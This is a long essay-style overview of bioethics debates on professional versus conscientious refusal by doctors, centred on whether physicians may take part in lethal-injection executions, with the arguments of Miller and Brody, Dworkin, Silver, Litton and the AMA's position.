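# Execution, Enhancement and Assisted Dying: When the Purposes of a Role Justify Refusing a Request

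## How the purposes of medicine can be grounds for refusing a request

Doctors often refuse requests that the law allows them to grant. Most of these refusals are routine, as when a surgeon declines to perform an operation that is unlikely to work or a family doctor declines to prescribe antibiotics for a virus. Others rest on the claim that the act lies outside the purposes of medicine altogether. Medical ethicists have debated that claim in the cases of executions, enhancement (using medical means to improve appearance or performance when there is no disease or injury to treat) and assisted dying. Assisted dying includes both assisted suicide, in which the patient takes the drug, and voluntary euthanasia, in which a clinician gives it.

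A prison warden asks a doctor to give a condemned prisoner a lethal injection. An athlete asks for anabolic steroids to perform better. A woman of eighty-five in a nursing home, bedridden, incontinent and going blind, asks her doctor to help her die. The bioethicists Miller and Brody (1995) discuss versions of all three requests in *Professional Integrity and Physician-Assisted Death*. Even if the law permits each act, a doctor might refuse all three requests on the ground that they fall outside the purposes of medicine.

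Spelled out, the reply is an argument with three premises.

1. Medicine has certain ends, and a doctor takes them on with the role.
2. The requested act serves none of these ends, or it defeats one of them.
3. A doctor, acting as a doctor, must not do what serves none of medicine's ends or defeats one.

The doctor must therefore refuse, even if the act is legal and a patient or a state requests it. A role end is a purpose of the kind named in the first premise, one that a role exists to serve.

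The argument is about what is wrong for someone "acting as a doctor", and it leaves open whether the act is wrong for people in general. Miller and Brody oppose medical participation in executions, but they say expressly that their position does not depend on capital punishment being immoral, so a supporter of the death penalty could agree with them.

The argument applies even when there is no doubt about the requester's state of mind. Miller and Brody imagine a modern Oedipus who asks a doctor to blind him painlessly because of terrible sins he committed unknowingly. A doctor might refuse because the request seems deranged, but in their view the doctor also has a separate reason, which is that mutilating bodies on demand is no part of a doctor's work. They also cite requests for female circumcision, which come from tradition and give no sign of derangement. Informed consent does not remove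 this objection, because a doctor is not, in their phrase, "a morally neutral technician".

The second premise can be true either because the act serves no end of medicine or because it defeats one, and these two claims need different support. Snyder Belousek (2026), in *Do not harm*, describes a healthy man who has been fascinated by his appendix since he studied anatomy and wants a surgeon to remove it so that he can keep it in a jar. The operation plainly serves no medical end. When an act is disputed, however, showing that it serves no medical end requires a complete list of medicine's ends, because the act might serve one that the list omits. Showing that an act defeats an end can rely on an incomplete list, but it requires an explanation of why the damage the act does counts as defeat when the damage done by chemotherapy does not.

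Most of the resistance is to the first premise. Curlin and Tollefsen (2019), in *Conscience and the Way of Medicine*, think the premise is commonly accepted in other professions. People expect a teacher to turn down a student's request that runs against the purposes of teaching, and they expect the same of lawyers and their clients. Curlin and Tollefsen criticize what they call the "provider of services model", on which a doctor owes the patient any legal and feasible intervention that fits the patient's own idea of well-being. On that model, "that is not what medicine is for" has almost no content. Ofengenden (2025), in *Are Conscientious Refusal and Conscientious Provision Mutually Exclusive?*, discusses a similar distinction, proposed by Kulesa and Giubilini, between "pathocentric" views of medicine, which limit it to preventing and treating disease, and "interest-centric" views, which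 extend it to the patient's wider interests. Palliative care belongs to medicine on both views, but assisted dying belongs to it only on the interest-centric view. Ofengenden finds the division too rigid because medicine's goals are plural and often conflict.

### Professional refusal and conscientious refusal

A doctor who refuses a request because it falls outside the purposes of medicine is making a professional refusal, which implies that no doctor should do the act. In a conscientious refusal, the doctor declines because the act violates their own moral convictions, though the profession may permit it.

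The philosopher Mark Wicclair gave the most influential account of the distinction between conscientious and professional refusals, and Snyder Belousek adopts his definitions. A refusal is conscientious if providing the service would conflict with the doctor's core moral beliefs and the doctor refuses for that reason. Core beliefs are those that matter most to a person, so that acting against them feels like self-betrayal. A refusal is professional if it is based on the profession's norms and standards, or on the doctor's understanding of them. Declining an operation because it is too risky is a standard example. Refusing to perform an abortion is the usual example of a conscientious refusal. Miller and Brody hold that abortion is compatible with the norms of medicine and that doctors of integrity perform it, but that a doctor who conscientiously opposes abortion need not.

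Whether a doctor's refusal is conscientious or professional affects what others should do. If it is conscientious, a colleague may do the act, and the remaining questions are about referral and how far an employer should accommodate the objector. But if the refusal is professional and correct, colleagues should refuse too, and the profession has a reason to prohibit the act in its code.

The act a doctor refuses to perform does not show whether the refusal is professional or conscientious. Snyder Belousek describes two doctors who refuse the same request, such as the one for the appendix in a jar. Physician A reasons from medicine's aim of restoring and maintaining health to a duty not to harm a patient's health. Physician B reaches the same duty from a personal belief that harming others is wrong. Both apply the same criteria, but A's refusal is professional and B's is conscientious.

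*Refusals to perform ritual circumcision*, a study of doctors' reasoning, cites Magelssen, who used an example case to question whether the line between professional and personal refusals is sharp in practice. Curlin and Tollefsen go further, arguing that "personal" in these debates means only "not professional", which has no meaning until someone says what doctors profess. Whether or not one accepts their own view of medicine, this implies that the line can be no firmer than the account of medicine's norms used to draw it.

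### Four accounts of where the norms come from

Ethicists use "the internal morality of medicine" to mean the norms that follow from medicine's own ends and practice rather than from general ethics or law. Internalists believe that medicine's ends generate moral norms, while externalists, including Robert Veatch, believe that such norms must come from outside medicine. In *A Method in Search of a Purpose*, Arras (2001) sorted the internalists into four groups.

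Essentialists derive the norms of medicine from its nature. Leon Kass takes healing to be its essence and concludes that doctors must never kill. Edmund Pellegrino started from the meeting between a sick person and someone who offers help. Olivieri (2018) explains in *Recta Ratio Agibilium in a medical context* that Pellegrino thought illness makes the patient vulnerable and unequal, that doctors publicly promise to serve such people, and that the end of medicine is therefore the good of the patient. This good has four components: the patient's idea of the ultimate good, the human capacity for reasoned choice, the patient's view of what is good in the present situation, and the biomedical good. To illustrate how duties follow from the end of medicine, Arras says that someone who understands medicine as healing will conclude that doctors must treat patients with HIV and must not perform cosmetic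 surgery. Curlin and Tollefsen defend a current essentialist view, in which the end is the patient's health, objectively understood.

The practical precondition account requires much less. It concerns the norms doctors must follow for medicine to function at all. Confidentiality is the classic example, because patients who cannot trust a doctor with their secrets will withhold information the doctor needs, or stay away. People who disagree about medicine's true purpose can still accept this, provided they want doctors and patients to keep dealing with each other. Arras compares the account to the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's "internal morality of law", a set of eight conditions for making law successfully, including that rules be public, clear and possible to follow. A ruler who ignores these conditions fails to make law, but a regime could meet all eight and still make unjust laws.

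According to historical professionalism, medicine's ethical rules get their authority from what doctors have agreed among themselves over time. Arras describes this as an ethic "about physicians, by physicians, and for physicians". An opponent of assisted suicide who takes this approach would point to the profession's nearly continuous opposition since the Hippocratic Oath and would not need a theory of healing. The rules can change when doctors change their minds. Before 1981, for example, the American Medical Association condemned all advertising by doctors as a grave breach of medical morality.

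In *The internal morality of medicine*, Miller and Brody defend an evolutionary account. They too start from the goals of clinical medicine and from duties that constrain how doctors pursue them, but they expect both to develop as the profession and society respond to each other. The duty to treat contagious patients developed this way. Arras notes that in earlier centuries doctors such as Thomas Sydenham left a plague-stricken city with their rich patrons, and that no single norm forbade it. Later, licensing laws gave doctors a monopoly on treating the sick, and in exchange doctors largely accepted a responsibility to treat everyone in need. Miller and Brody warn against treating any one duty as fixed and absolute. Some doctors who saw prolonging life as such a duty overrode competent patients who had refused treatment.

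All four accounts could support refusing the warden's request, but different findings would undermine the refusal in each case. An essentialist would say that an execution heals nobody, and would have to reconsider only if healing turned out not to be the essence of medicine. A defender of the practical precondition account would need evidence that patients lose trust in doctors who help with executions. For a historical professionalist, a change of mind among doctors could be enough to undermine the refusal. A defender of the evolutionary account would have to look at medicine's present goals and duties and how they came about. Arras doubts that any of the four can settle a disputed case from inside medicine.

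### The Hastings Center's goals

An argument from medicine's ends needs a statement of what they are. The best-known list comes from the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute whose founder, Daniel Callahan, convened an international project on the question. *The Goals of Medicine*, the project's 1999 book, drew on teams in fourteen countries that included doctors, nurses, philosophers, theologians and lawyers. The project's report of 1996 set out four goals:

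1. to prevent disease and injury, and to promote and maintain health;
2. to relieve the pain and suffering that maladies cause;
3. to care for and cure people with a malady, and to care for those whom medicine cannot cure;
4. to avoid premature death and to pursue a peaceful one.

Anderson (2007), in *What we talk about when we talk about goals*, thought that people might argue over the wording of the Hastings list of medicine's goals but would find its substance hard to dispute. She was introducing a journal issue on patients who ask for things they may not medically need, such as cosmetic surgery or help in choosing a child's sex, and she expected that considering medicine's goals would help doctors decide how to respond. Hofmann (2022), in *Managing the moral expansion of medicine*, is less hopeful. He observes that long debate over the proper goals of medicine has produced no consensus,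 and that even cancer screening that leads to overdiagnosis and needless treatment fits the Hastings list.

The list also lacks an order of priority. Boorse notes in *Goals of Medicine* that the Hastings report considered fixed priorities among the goals neither helpful nor really possible. A doctor who believes that relieving a patient's suffering would mean hastening death will find both considerations on the list, but no guidance on which should give way.

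### Miller and Brody's test

Miller and Brody offer something closer to a procedure. They describe it as a standard of professional integrity, which means acting consistently with the ends and duties of one's profession, as distinct from one's private values. An act has to serve a goal of medicine, and it has to be an acceptable means to that goal. In 1995 they named three goals:

- healing, which they understand broadly: saving life, curing disease, repairing injury, restoring function, easing pain and helping patients cope with illness that will not go away;
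- promoting health, for example through vaccination, advice on diet and exercise, prenatal care and the normal delivery of babies;
- helping patients achieve a peaceful and dignified death, which includes relieving suffering, planning limits on treatment, and forgoing life-sustaining treatment that burdens a patient more than it helps.

The third goal may look like a device for letting assisted dying in. Miller and Brody reply that Callahan argued eloquently for the same goal while remaining a firm opponent of doctors' involvement in suicide. Someone who accepts the goal still has to decide which means to it are legitimate, and four duties govern that:

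- competence: a doctor must have and use at least a minimum of knowledge and skill, including the ability to communicate with patients;
- no disproportionate harm: a doctor may cause harm only where the prospect of medical benefit balances it, as it can in chemotherapy;
- no fraudulent misrepresentation of medicine: a doctor must not perform acts that pose as medical practice but conflict with its goals;
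- fidelity to the patient: a doctor must neither abuse the patient's trust nor abandon the patient.

The test can rule out more than the argument from purposes alone because it covers means as well as ends. An act may serve a good goal and still fail the test because the doctor does it incompetently or betrays the patient in doing it.

An uncontroversial case shows how medicine's goals and duties can justify a refusal. Miller and Brody describe a doctor who writes "ears normal" in a record without having looked at the ears, which they call a very basic violation of professional integrity. Suppose a patient in a hurry asks for this to get a form signed. The false entry would not heal anyone, promote anyone's health or help anyone die peacefully, so it would serve none of medicine's goals. It would also violate the doctor's duties. Competence requires gathering facts about the patient carefully,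 which the doctor would not have done. An infection might go untreated, with no medical benefit to offset the risk. The entry would present a guess as a finding, misleading any clinician who later relied on it, at the patient's expense. The patient's consent would not change any of this. The grounds for refusing are professional because they do not depend on the doctor's personal convictions, and every other doctor should refuse too.

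A physician can also fulfill one of these duties while violating others. Miller and Brody describe a surgeon who performs unnecessary operations to raise his income. He may be technically excellent and so meet the duty of competence, but he harms patients without a compensating benefit. He also misrepresents medicine, because the public may conclude from his example that people need surgery far more often than they do.

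Few requests are as easy to judge as the false entry. In an earlier article about managed care, also called *The internal morality of medicine*, Brody and Miller separate clear violations from borderline or controversial cases. The duties are also prima facie, meaning they bind unless something weightier overrides them. Even a clear answer from the test is only part of a moral judgment, because Miller and Brody place respect for patient autonomy, social utility and justice outside professional integrity. An act that passes the test may still be wrong on one of those grounds. And when they conclude that integrity allows a doctor to do something, they do not infer that a doctor who declines has failed in a duty.

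## Lethal injection: the arguments over whether a doctor may take part

Miller and Brody apply their test to executions and conclude that a doctor who takes part in one violates professional integrity. Taking part means doing anything that professional codes count as helping to carry out an execution, from choosing a vein to monitoring vital signs. Their main objection is that the doctor acts for the state, whereas ethical medical practice centers on the patient. A lethal injection treats no illness, serves no other goal of medicine, and isn't given for the prisoner's benefit. The doctor and the prisoner may not even have a doctor-patient relationship in any ordinary sense.

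Miller and Brody then consider a harder case, in which the doctor has a relationship with the prisoner and the prisoner asks for help. A man on death row knows the doctor who looks after the inmates. The state plans to electrocute him, and he asks this doctor to give him a lethal injection instead. The prison authorities do not object. Miller and Brody accept that the injection may be more humane than the usual method, but they still think the doctor must refuse. The injection would not treat any medical problem, and the prisoner would never have chosen to die at a doctor's hands if the state had not condemned him. In killing him, the doctor would serve the state's interest in ending his life. They find no reason strong enough to override a doctor's duty not to help bring about a patient's death.

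Miller and Brody's verdict is hard to reconcile with their own list of medicine's goals, which includes helping patients achieve a peaceful and dignified death. A man facing the electric chair who asks for an injection wants something very similar. They can answer that the goal covers only people whose suffering comes from illness or injury, but their argument then depends mostly on that restriction, which needs its own defense. Their point about coercion has a similar gap. The eighty-five-year-old woman in the nursing home would not have chosen death either if illness had not wrecked her life, and they think a doctor may sometimes grant a request like hers. The difference is that a government put the prisoner in his position and a disease put her in hers, and Miller and Brody need to explain why that should matter to a doctor.

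Edmund Pellegrino, who took healing to be the essence of medicine, can justify refusal more easily. Litton (2013), in *Physician Participation in Executions, the Morality of Capital Punishment*, describes Pellegrino's response to almost the same case, in which an inmate with a long-standing relationship to a doctor asks for the injection and would regard it as a kindness. Pellegrino thought the doctor must refuse because killing contradicts medicine's purpose. That reasoning also rules out euthanasia for every patient, however badly they suffer. Anyone who wants to bar doctors from taking part in executions but allow some of them to perform euthanasia needs a principle that separates the two.

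### Dworkin, Silver and Varelius

In 2002 the philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposed a principle that seems to do this. On his view, a doctor misuses medical skill when an act both harms the patient's health interests and goes against the patient's wishes, but not when it does only one of these. The table applies the principle to four people.

| Person | Does the act harm their health? | Is it against their wishes? | Misuse of medical skill? |
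|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner who does not want to die | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prisoner who has dropped his appeals and accepts execution | Yes | No | No |
| Living kidney donor | Yes | No | No |
| Patient seeking euthanasia | Yes, if death counts as a harm to health | No | No |

Kidney donation shows why Dworkin needs both conditions. A surgeon who takes a kidney from a healthy person harms the donor and exposes them to the risks of an operation, all to benefit someone else. A flat rule against harming patients would forbid this, yet hardly anyone thinks the surgeon does wrong. The operation is acceptable because the donor wants it, and the same reasoning applies to a patient who asks for euthanasia.

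In the second row, the prisoner has given up his appeals and agrees to the injection, so only one of Dworkin's conditions holds and his principle gives the doctor no reason to refuse. A prisoner can sincerely prefer execution to decades in a cell, though one could argue that nobody on death row chooses freely. Terminal illness also leaves people with few options, but that doesn't make their choices worthless. A ban on all participation therefore has to rest on something besides the prisoner's unwillingness.

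Silver (2003), in *Lethal injection, autonomy and the proper ends of medicine*, agreed with Dworkin that doctors should stay out of executions but thought Dworkin had given the wrong reason. Silver argued that Dworkin's principle would not establish the conclusion even if it were valid, and that it is not valid because it treats promoting a patient's autonomy as one of the proper ends of medicine. For Silver, respect for autonomy limits how doctors may pursue those ends but is not one of them. A surgeon who repairs a hernia, for example, needs the patient's consent, but the purpose of the operation is to restore the patient's health, not to carry out the patient's choice.

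On this view, a doctor must ask whether an act serves an end of medicine before asking whether the patient agrees to it. Consent cannot make a non-medical act medical, although a patient can still stop a doctor from doing something that medicine supports. If an execution serves no medical end, a doctor should refuse to take part whether the prisoner has dropped his appeals or is still fighting the sentence.

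Silver's approach deals with the second row of the table but makes the last two rows harder. Removing a kidney does nothing for the donor's health, but a defender of transplants can reply that it restores the recipient's health, which is a medical end, and that the donor's consent makes the surgeon's part permissible. Euthanasia is harder to defend this way because there is no second patient. To count it as medicine, a defender has to include the relief of suffering or a peaceful death among medicine's ends, and then a prisoner who fears a painful execution can appeal to the same end.

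Dworkin (2003) answered in the same issue of *Bioethics*, under the same title, and ended in doubt. He could not then think of acceptable moral principles that would bar doctors from lethal injections without also condemning two things he wanted to allow, euthanasia under certain conditions and some organ-donation surgery. Varelius (2007), in *Execution by Lethal Injection, Euthanasia, Organ-Donation and the Proper Goals of Medicine*, criticized both men's views and proposed principles meant to support all three judgments.

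It is easy to write a rule that gives the three answers. Suppose a doctor may harm a patient's health only with that patient's consent and only for the good of that patient or another one. This rule allows the doctor to harm the donor and the patient seeking euthanasia, but not either prisoner, because the doctor would be harming them for the state. It is harder to find a rule that people would accept for reasons other than its results. A supporter of the death penalty will ask why the good of another patient can justify a harm when justice cannot. The rule also gives no clear answer about Miller and Brody's prisoner, who asks for the injection because it would be better for him than the electric chair.

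### The argument from sparing pain

Defenders of participation point out that the prisoner will die whatever the doctor does. The injection obviously harms him compared with staying alive, but a doctor's help benefits him compared with a badly performed execution. He may well want that help even though he does not want to die. So the answers in the first row of the table depend on which alternative one has in mind.

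The usual procedure at the time of this debate was to give the prisoner an anesthetic, then a drug that paralyzes the muscles, and then one that stops the heart. If the anesthetic fails, the prisoner can suffocate while conscious and unable to move or make a sound. Anesthesiologists train for years to prevent and detect this. Litton cites the Kentucky prison warden whose job was to check that prisoners were unconscious, and who admitted in litigation that he did not know what to look for.

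*Physician Participation in Capital Punishment* (Waisel, 2007) makes the most direct argument for letting doctors take part. Waisel, an anesthesiologist, leaves aside whether states should execute anyone. He argues that if states execute people legally and will continue to do so, they should look for humane methods. Botched executions hurt prisoners needlessly, and he considers it honorable for doctors to reduce that harm, so he concludes that organized medicine has an obligation to permit them to. In his view, doctors could plan the procedure for a particular prisoner, insert the intravenous line and give the drugs themselves when necessary to ensure what he calls a good death.

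Carlo Musso, a doctor in Georgia who provides health care to prisoners, came to a similar view although he opposes capital punishment. Voice of America reported that his first reaction to the request was to think how horrible it must be for a doctor to look after an inmate on death row and years later take part in his execution. Miller and Brody imagined a very similar case. Musso has nevertheless taken part in executions, and according to Litton he regards refusal as abandoning a dying patient. His argument appeals to one of medicine's own norms, since Miller and Brody say that fidelity includes a duty not to abandon patients. The physician Sandeep Jauhar, who also opposes the death penalty, argued for participation in a newspaper article, and *Why it's not OK for doctors to participate in executions* (2017) was written in reply.

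The philosophers Lawrence Nelson and Brandon Ashby are more cautious. They count the record of botched executions among the strongest arguments for participation, but conclude that taking part "neither fully advances the ethical ideals of medicine nor is strictly anathema to them" (quoted in Hastings Center, 2011, *Physician participation in lethal injection executions should not be banned*). They would let each doctor decide, though they accept that a private medical association may oppose participation and discipline members who take part. If they are right, a doctor who declines is making a conscientious refusal rather than a professional one.

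Opponents of participation answer that even a painless execution kills someone who does not want to die. Doctors also bring about death when they withdraw life support, but the ethics council of the American Medical Association (AMA) has argued that this differs from execution in two ways. A patient who stops treatment chooses to risk death, while a prisoner dies against his will. And when treatment stops, the main cause of death is the underlying disease, while in an execution it is the injection.

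Litton rejects both. He points out that the patient did not choose the disease any more than the prisoner chose the sentence. Each could choose whether a doctor helps, and the law could give the prisoner that choice. If consent is what matters, the council has an argument for asking prisoners whether they want a doctor, which is much weaker than an argument for keeping doctors away from all of them. Boehnlein (2013), in *Should Physicians Participate in State-Ordered Executions?*, relies on consent to distinguish lethal injection from assisted suicide, so the same reply applies. He is right that prisoners currently have no say, but he would need another argument to oppose a doctor taking part at the prisoner's request.

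On causation, Litton imagines two patients with the same disease, both on life support. One asks her doctor to withdraw it, and the doctor does. The other wants to live, but a malicious doctor disconnects her. The physical causes are the same in both cases, yet people will say that the disease killed the first woman and the doctor killed the second, because they have already judged that the second doctor did wrong. In the same way, calling the doctor at an execution the main cause of death depends on a prior view of what doctors owe to prisoners. This is a good objection to the word "main", but a weaker one to the simpler observation that the person who pushes the syringe kills the prisoner.

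The American Medical Association's *Capital Punishment*, an opinion in its code of ethics, permits a doctor to give tranquilizers to a prisoner who asks for them while awaiting execution, but forbids giving them as part of the execution. The opinion thus distinguishes relieving a condemned prisoner's suffering from helping the execution go smoothly. This distinction can seem weak in practice. In a three-drug execution, a doctor who only made sure that the anesthetic worked could claim to be acting within the spirit of the opinion, since other people would give the drugs that kill. Litton notes that this claim fails when a state uses an overdose of a single anesthetic, because the drug that spares the prisoner pain also kills him.

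Some opponents doubt that the real aim is to relieve pain. *Breach of Trust*, a 1994 report by the American College of Physicians, Human Rights Watch and two other organizations, suggests that prison authorities recruit doctors partly to make the killing look legitimate. The authorities may have this motive without the doctor sharing it, and it would not make the prisoner's pain any less real.

A comparison with torture raises another objection to the argument. Suppose a government is going to torture a prisoner, and a doctor could limit the pain or prevent permanent injury. If it would be wrong for the doctor to join in, then the fact that someone will suffer anyway, and would suffer less with a doctor there, cannot be enough to justify taking part. But Litton cites an article on torture by Lepora and Millum, who argue that a doctor's duty can be unclear even in such a case. The comparison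 also assumes that execution, like torture, is a grave wrong whoever carries it out, and supporters of the death penalty will deny this. Anyone who wants to defend the comparison then has to argue that the death penalty is unjust, which Miller and Brody and the AMA were trying to avoid.

### Using medical skill for the state

Both sides sometimes start from the premise that an execution is not a medical procedure. Jay Chapman, the Oklahoma doctor behind the three-drug method, concluded that medical ethics therefore does not apply to it. *Breach of Trust*, by the American College of Physicians and other organizations, concluded that doctors must therefore have nothing to do with it. The premise alone supports neither conclusion, because both depend on whether a doctor in the execution chamber is acting as a doctor.

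Boehnlein reports that Robert Truog, a critic of participation, thinks a doctor could join a firing squad, since any citizen can fire a rifle, but could not give a lethal injection, because that takes medical skill. Boehnlein adds that the absence of a doctor–patient relationship makes no difference, since the prison, the state and the public all see the doctor as filling a medical role. On this view, a doctor acts as a doctor whenever they use medical skill on someone, and may then do only what medicine's purposes allow.

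Litton thinks judging doctors by medicine's essence would condemn far too much. A doctor running a clinical trial may perform a biopsy or lumbar puncture that the participant does not need, only to measure a result. A forensic psychiatrist may examine a defendant who faces the death penalty and then testify that nothing supports his claim of mental impairment. Neither doctor is healing anyone, and the psychiatrist's work may help to get the defendant executed. By that standard, Litton says, an unneeded research procedure is arguably worse than helping at an execution. The researcher is not trying to relieve pain, and trial participants often mistake research for treatment, which no prisoner does with a lethal injection.

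Litton thinks medicine accepts research because the knowledge is valuable to society and researchers can pursue it while respecting the people they study. Researchers must keep the risks low and in proportion to the likely benefits, and tell participants the truth about the study. He argues that the reasons for letting doctors work outside the ethics of ordinary care would also apply to executions if capital punishment had great social value, either because justice required it or because it prevented murders better than other penalties do. The doctor would still have to respect the prisoner by trying to spare him pain.

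An obvious objection is that exposing someone to a small risk is very different from killing them. Litton answers that, if the punishment is justified, doctors need not regard killing as its goal, just as they need not regard exposing people to risk as the goal of research. This is the weakest step in his argument. A trial can succeed completely without harming any participant, but an execution fails if the prisoner survives, because the death is the means by which the punishment achieves whatever it achieves. Litton concedes that doctors would find it much harder to give a lethal injection than to take a biopsy, and he concludes that no law or institution should ever force a doctor to give the injection.

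Letting benefits to other people count at all is also dangerous. Michael Keane had argued that doctors who refuse to take part may prolong the suffering of murder victims' families. In response, Wilkinson and Douglas (2008), in *Consequentialism and the Death Penalty*, describe a patient whose relatives hate him so much that his survival causes them great distress. If relief for third parties could justify a doctor in killing, it might justify killing this patient, or killing one patient and using the organs to save five others. Wilkinson and Douglas are sympathetic to judging acts by their consequences, but they think Keane's argument would justify too much.

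Litton's version is safer because he appeals to the social value of executions only on the assumption that an execution does not violate the prisoner's rights. The hated patient has done nothing to forfeit his right to live. Some people think a murderer has, but anyone who says so is taking a position on the death penalty.

### Whether the justice of the death penalty matters

The AMA holds that deciding whether doctors may take part in executions doesn't require a position on capital punishment. Its opinion calls a doctor's view of capital punishment a personal moral decision, but forbids every doctor to take part because medicine is a profession dedicated to preserving life when there is hope of doing so. Miller and Brody, who oppose participation, also separate the two questions, as do Waisel and the team of Nelson and Ashby, who defend it. Opponents of participation want an argument that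 supporters of the death penalty can accept, while its defenders suspect that many objections are indirect attempts to abolish the death penalty.

Robert Veatch, the externalist critic of medicine's internal morality, holds the opposite view. He thinks whether doctors may take part depends entirely on whether capital punishment is moral. A society that is right to execute criminals may define the role of doctor so that some doctors can help, but one that is wrong to execute them should not include the task in any medical role. Litton sees one clear attraction in this view. A doctor who believes that justice demands executions but that doctors are too good to carry them out leaves the killing to someone else, and so seems to claim a purity that other people must give up.

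Litton's position lies between the AMA's and Veatch's. He argues that nobody can judge whether doctors may take part in executions without some judgment about the death penalty, although that judgment may not settle the question. He gives the example of the objection that doctors make executions look humane and so help to keep them going. This counts against taking part only if there is something wrong with the death penalty. If justice requires the death penalty, making the public more comfortable with it is good.

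Complicity, which means sharing the guilt for another person's wrong by helping with it, works the same way. Litton borrows from criminal law, where someone who knowingly supplies a robber with a gun is an accomplice even if the robber would have found another, so a doctor cannot escape blame simply by saying that the prisoner would have died anyway. But complicity requires a wrong, so if the execution is just, the doctor is no more an accomplice than the judge is. A doctor who takes part in an unjust execution needs a justification, and sparing the prisoner agony might be one.

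Supporters of participation also rely on a judgment about how unjust the death penalty is. Kenneth Baum, who thinks doctors should help, admits that their presence may make executions look humane on the surface. He considers this a problem with the death penalty, not with participation, because a doctor's obligation is to the patient. Litton replies that doctors also have obligations to their fellow citizens. If the penalty is gravely unjust and a doctor can reduce the risk of pain only slightly, the duty to stand apart from the injustice may outweigh the duty to the prisoner. When Baum puts the prisoner's comfort first, he assumes that the death penalty is not that unjust.

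Litton responds to Veatch with the case of a woman who asks a gynecologist to reconstruct her hymen because her community demands that brides be virgins. The demand discriminates against women, and a doctor who operates helps to sustain it. But the doctor may be right to operate if her family might otherwise kill her. Similarly, an anesthesiologist who thinks the death penalty immoral could still have a compelling reason to spare a prisoner excruciating pain.

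Litton thinks that legislators who believe in the death penalty should require doctors or other highly trained medical staff to take part, because given their view, the case against participation is very weak. Legislators who oppose the penalty have a harder decision. They should favor a ban on participation if they think the penalty is barbaric and expect doctors to make little difference to the pain, but they may have to favor participation if they think the penalty is only narrowly unjustified and expect doctors to make a large difference.

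Miller and Brody could reply to Litton that professional integrity is only one part of medical ethics. They could agree that the justice of the penalty affects what a doctor should do all things considered, but maintain that a doctor who gives a lethal injection has stepped outside medicine whether or not the penalty is just. How well this reply works depends on the comparison with research. If the social value of an activity helps determine whether doctors may lend their skills to it, then whether taking part violates professional integrity also depends on whether executions are just. Their argument does not depend on the justice of executions if deliberate killing is too different from research for the comparison to hold.

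*Dr Death*, an article on the virtues of doctors, also calls separating the two questions untenable. It concludes, more permissively, that while the morality of the death penalty remains uncertain, a virtuous doctor might either refuse or take part in some aspects of an execution. Others who reject the separation have moved toward outright opposition. An editorial in *The Lancet*, which the Death Penalty Information Center (2023) summarized in *The Lancet Editorial*, condemned participation as contrary to the ethical foundation of the doctor's role and urged doctors to oppose capital punishment as well.

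One argument against participation might work whatever one thinks of the death penalty. Orin Guidry, as president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, told members to keep away from executions because patients who already fear surgery should not have to associate the operating room with a death chamber. Litton doubts that participation makes patients distrust doctors, and adds that the professional bans help prevent such distrust by letting the public see doctors who take part as rare outliers. He therefore thinks that medical associations have good reason to keep their bans even if the death penalty is just. If the associations and legislators who support the penalty both followed his advice, the state would require doctors to be present at executions while their profession forbade them to attend.

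## What happened when doctors refused to help states execute prisoners

Many American states have had laws that conflict with the medical profession's bans on taking part in executions. In 2006 the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande counted 38 states with a death penalty. Of these, 35 explicitly allowed doctors to take part in executions and 17 required it. Deborah Denno, a law professor who had compared the same laws, found that legislatures left most details of lethal injection to prison officials. A statute could therefore require a doctor without specifying what the doctor should do.

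States wanted doctors because lethal injection depends on skills that prison officers seldom have. Someone has to place a line in a vein and check that it stays there. Age, illness, obesity and past drug use can make this difficult. If no vein in the arms or legs is usable, the usual alternative is a central line, a tube into a large vein in the neck, chest or groin. John Greer, a retired hematologist quoted in NPR's *After failed execution, health workers say Tennessee's method flouts medical ethics* (2026), warned that a mistake can collapse a lung or cause heavy bleeding. He thinks only people who place such lines routinely should try. Someone also has to judge whether the prisoner is unconscious, which is especially hard after a drug has paralyzed him.

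Hanging, electrocution and shooting require neither of these skills. The political scientist Austin Sarat reviewed the records of American executions from 1890 to 2010 and classed about 7 percent of lethal injections as botched, compared with about 3 percent of all executions.

### The AMA's ban and the doctors who took part anyway

The American Medical Association's opinion defines participation broadly, as anything that would directly cause the prisoner's death, help someone else cause it, or set off the execution automatically. The table shows how this definition applies to some tasks a prison might give a doctor.

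| Task | Participation? |
|---|---|
| Choosing a vein, starting a line, or preparing, giving or supervising the drugs | Yes |
| Advising the execution team | Yes |
| Monitoring vital signs, even remotely | Yes |
| Attending as a doctor | Yes |
| Declaring the prisoner dead in the execution chamber | Yes, by implication |
| Certifying the death after someone else has declared it | No |
| Attending in a nonprofessional capacity at the prisoner's request | No |
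| Restoring a prisoner's mental competence so that the execution can go ahead | Yes |
| Relieving a mentally incompetent prisoner's extreme suffering | No |

The distinction between declaring and certifying a death has a practical basis. A doctor who checks for a heartbeat during an execution may find one, and if the team then gives more of the drug, the doctor's examination has helped to kill the prisoner.

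Most of the opinion calls for professional refusal, but it also protects conscientious refusal in one case. A doctor may testify about diagnoses that bear on whether a prisoner is mentally fit for execution, as long as a judge or hearing officer decides. Nobody should force a doctor to do this work against their personal beliefs, however, and a doctor who objects may transfer the prisoner to a colleague.

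The AMA cannot take away a doctor's license, and most American doctors do not belong to it. Many doctors did not know about its ban or did not agree with it. In 2000 Neil Farber and colleagues published a survey about eight tasks the AMA prohibits. Of the 482 doctors who replied, 80 percent found at least one of the tasks acceptable, 43 percent accepted injecting the lethal drugs, and 34 percent accepted all eight tasks. *In the Literature* (2000), a notice in the AMA's ethics journal, reported that a majority condoned colleagues taking part.

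A year later Farber's team asked doctors what they would do themselves. Of 413 respondents, 41 percent were willing to carry out at least one prohibited task, and 25 percent five or more. Only 3 percent knew of any guidelines on the subject. Doctors who approved of assisted suicide were more willing to help with executions. This is awkward for Miller and Brody, who would sometimes allow doctors to assist in suicide but would never allow them to help with executions.

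These were answers to a hypothetical question, and most of the doctors who received the second survey did not return it. Missouri got a very different response to a real request. In 2006 a federal judge ordered the state to have a board-certified anesthesiologist oversee its executions. Missouri wrote to 298 anesthesiologists, and none agreed. Their professional society was telling them not to take part, so they may have been less willing than doctors in general.

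A few doctors did agree in other states. Gawande interviewed four doctors and a nurse who had helped with at least 45 executions between them. According to The BMJ, he found no simple explanation for why they helped, although one doctor saw it as an end-of-life issue. Another had agreed only to watch the heart monitor, but when the technicians failed to find a vein, the team turned to him and he put in a central line. His experience supports the AMA's broad definition, because a doctor who comes only to observe will be under great pressure to help if something goes wrong.

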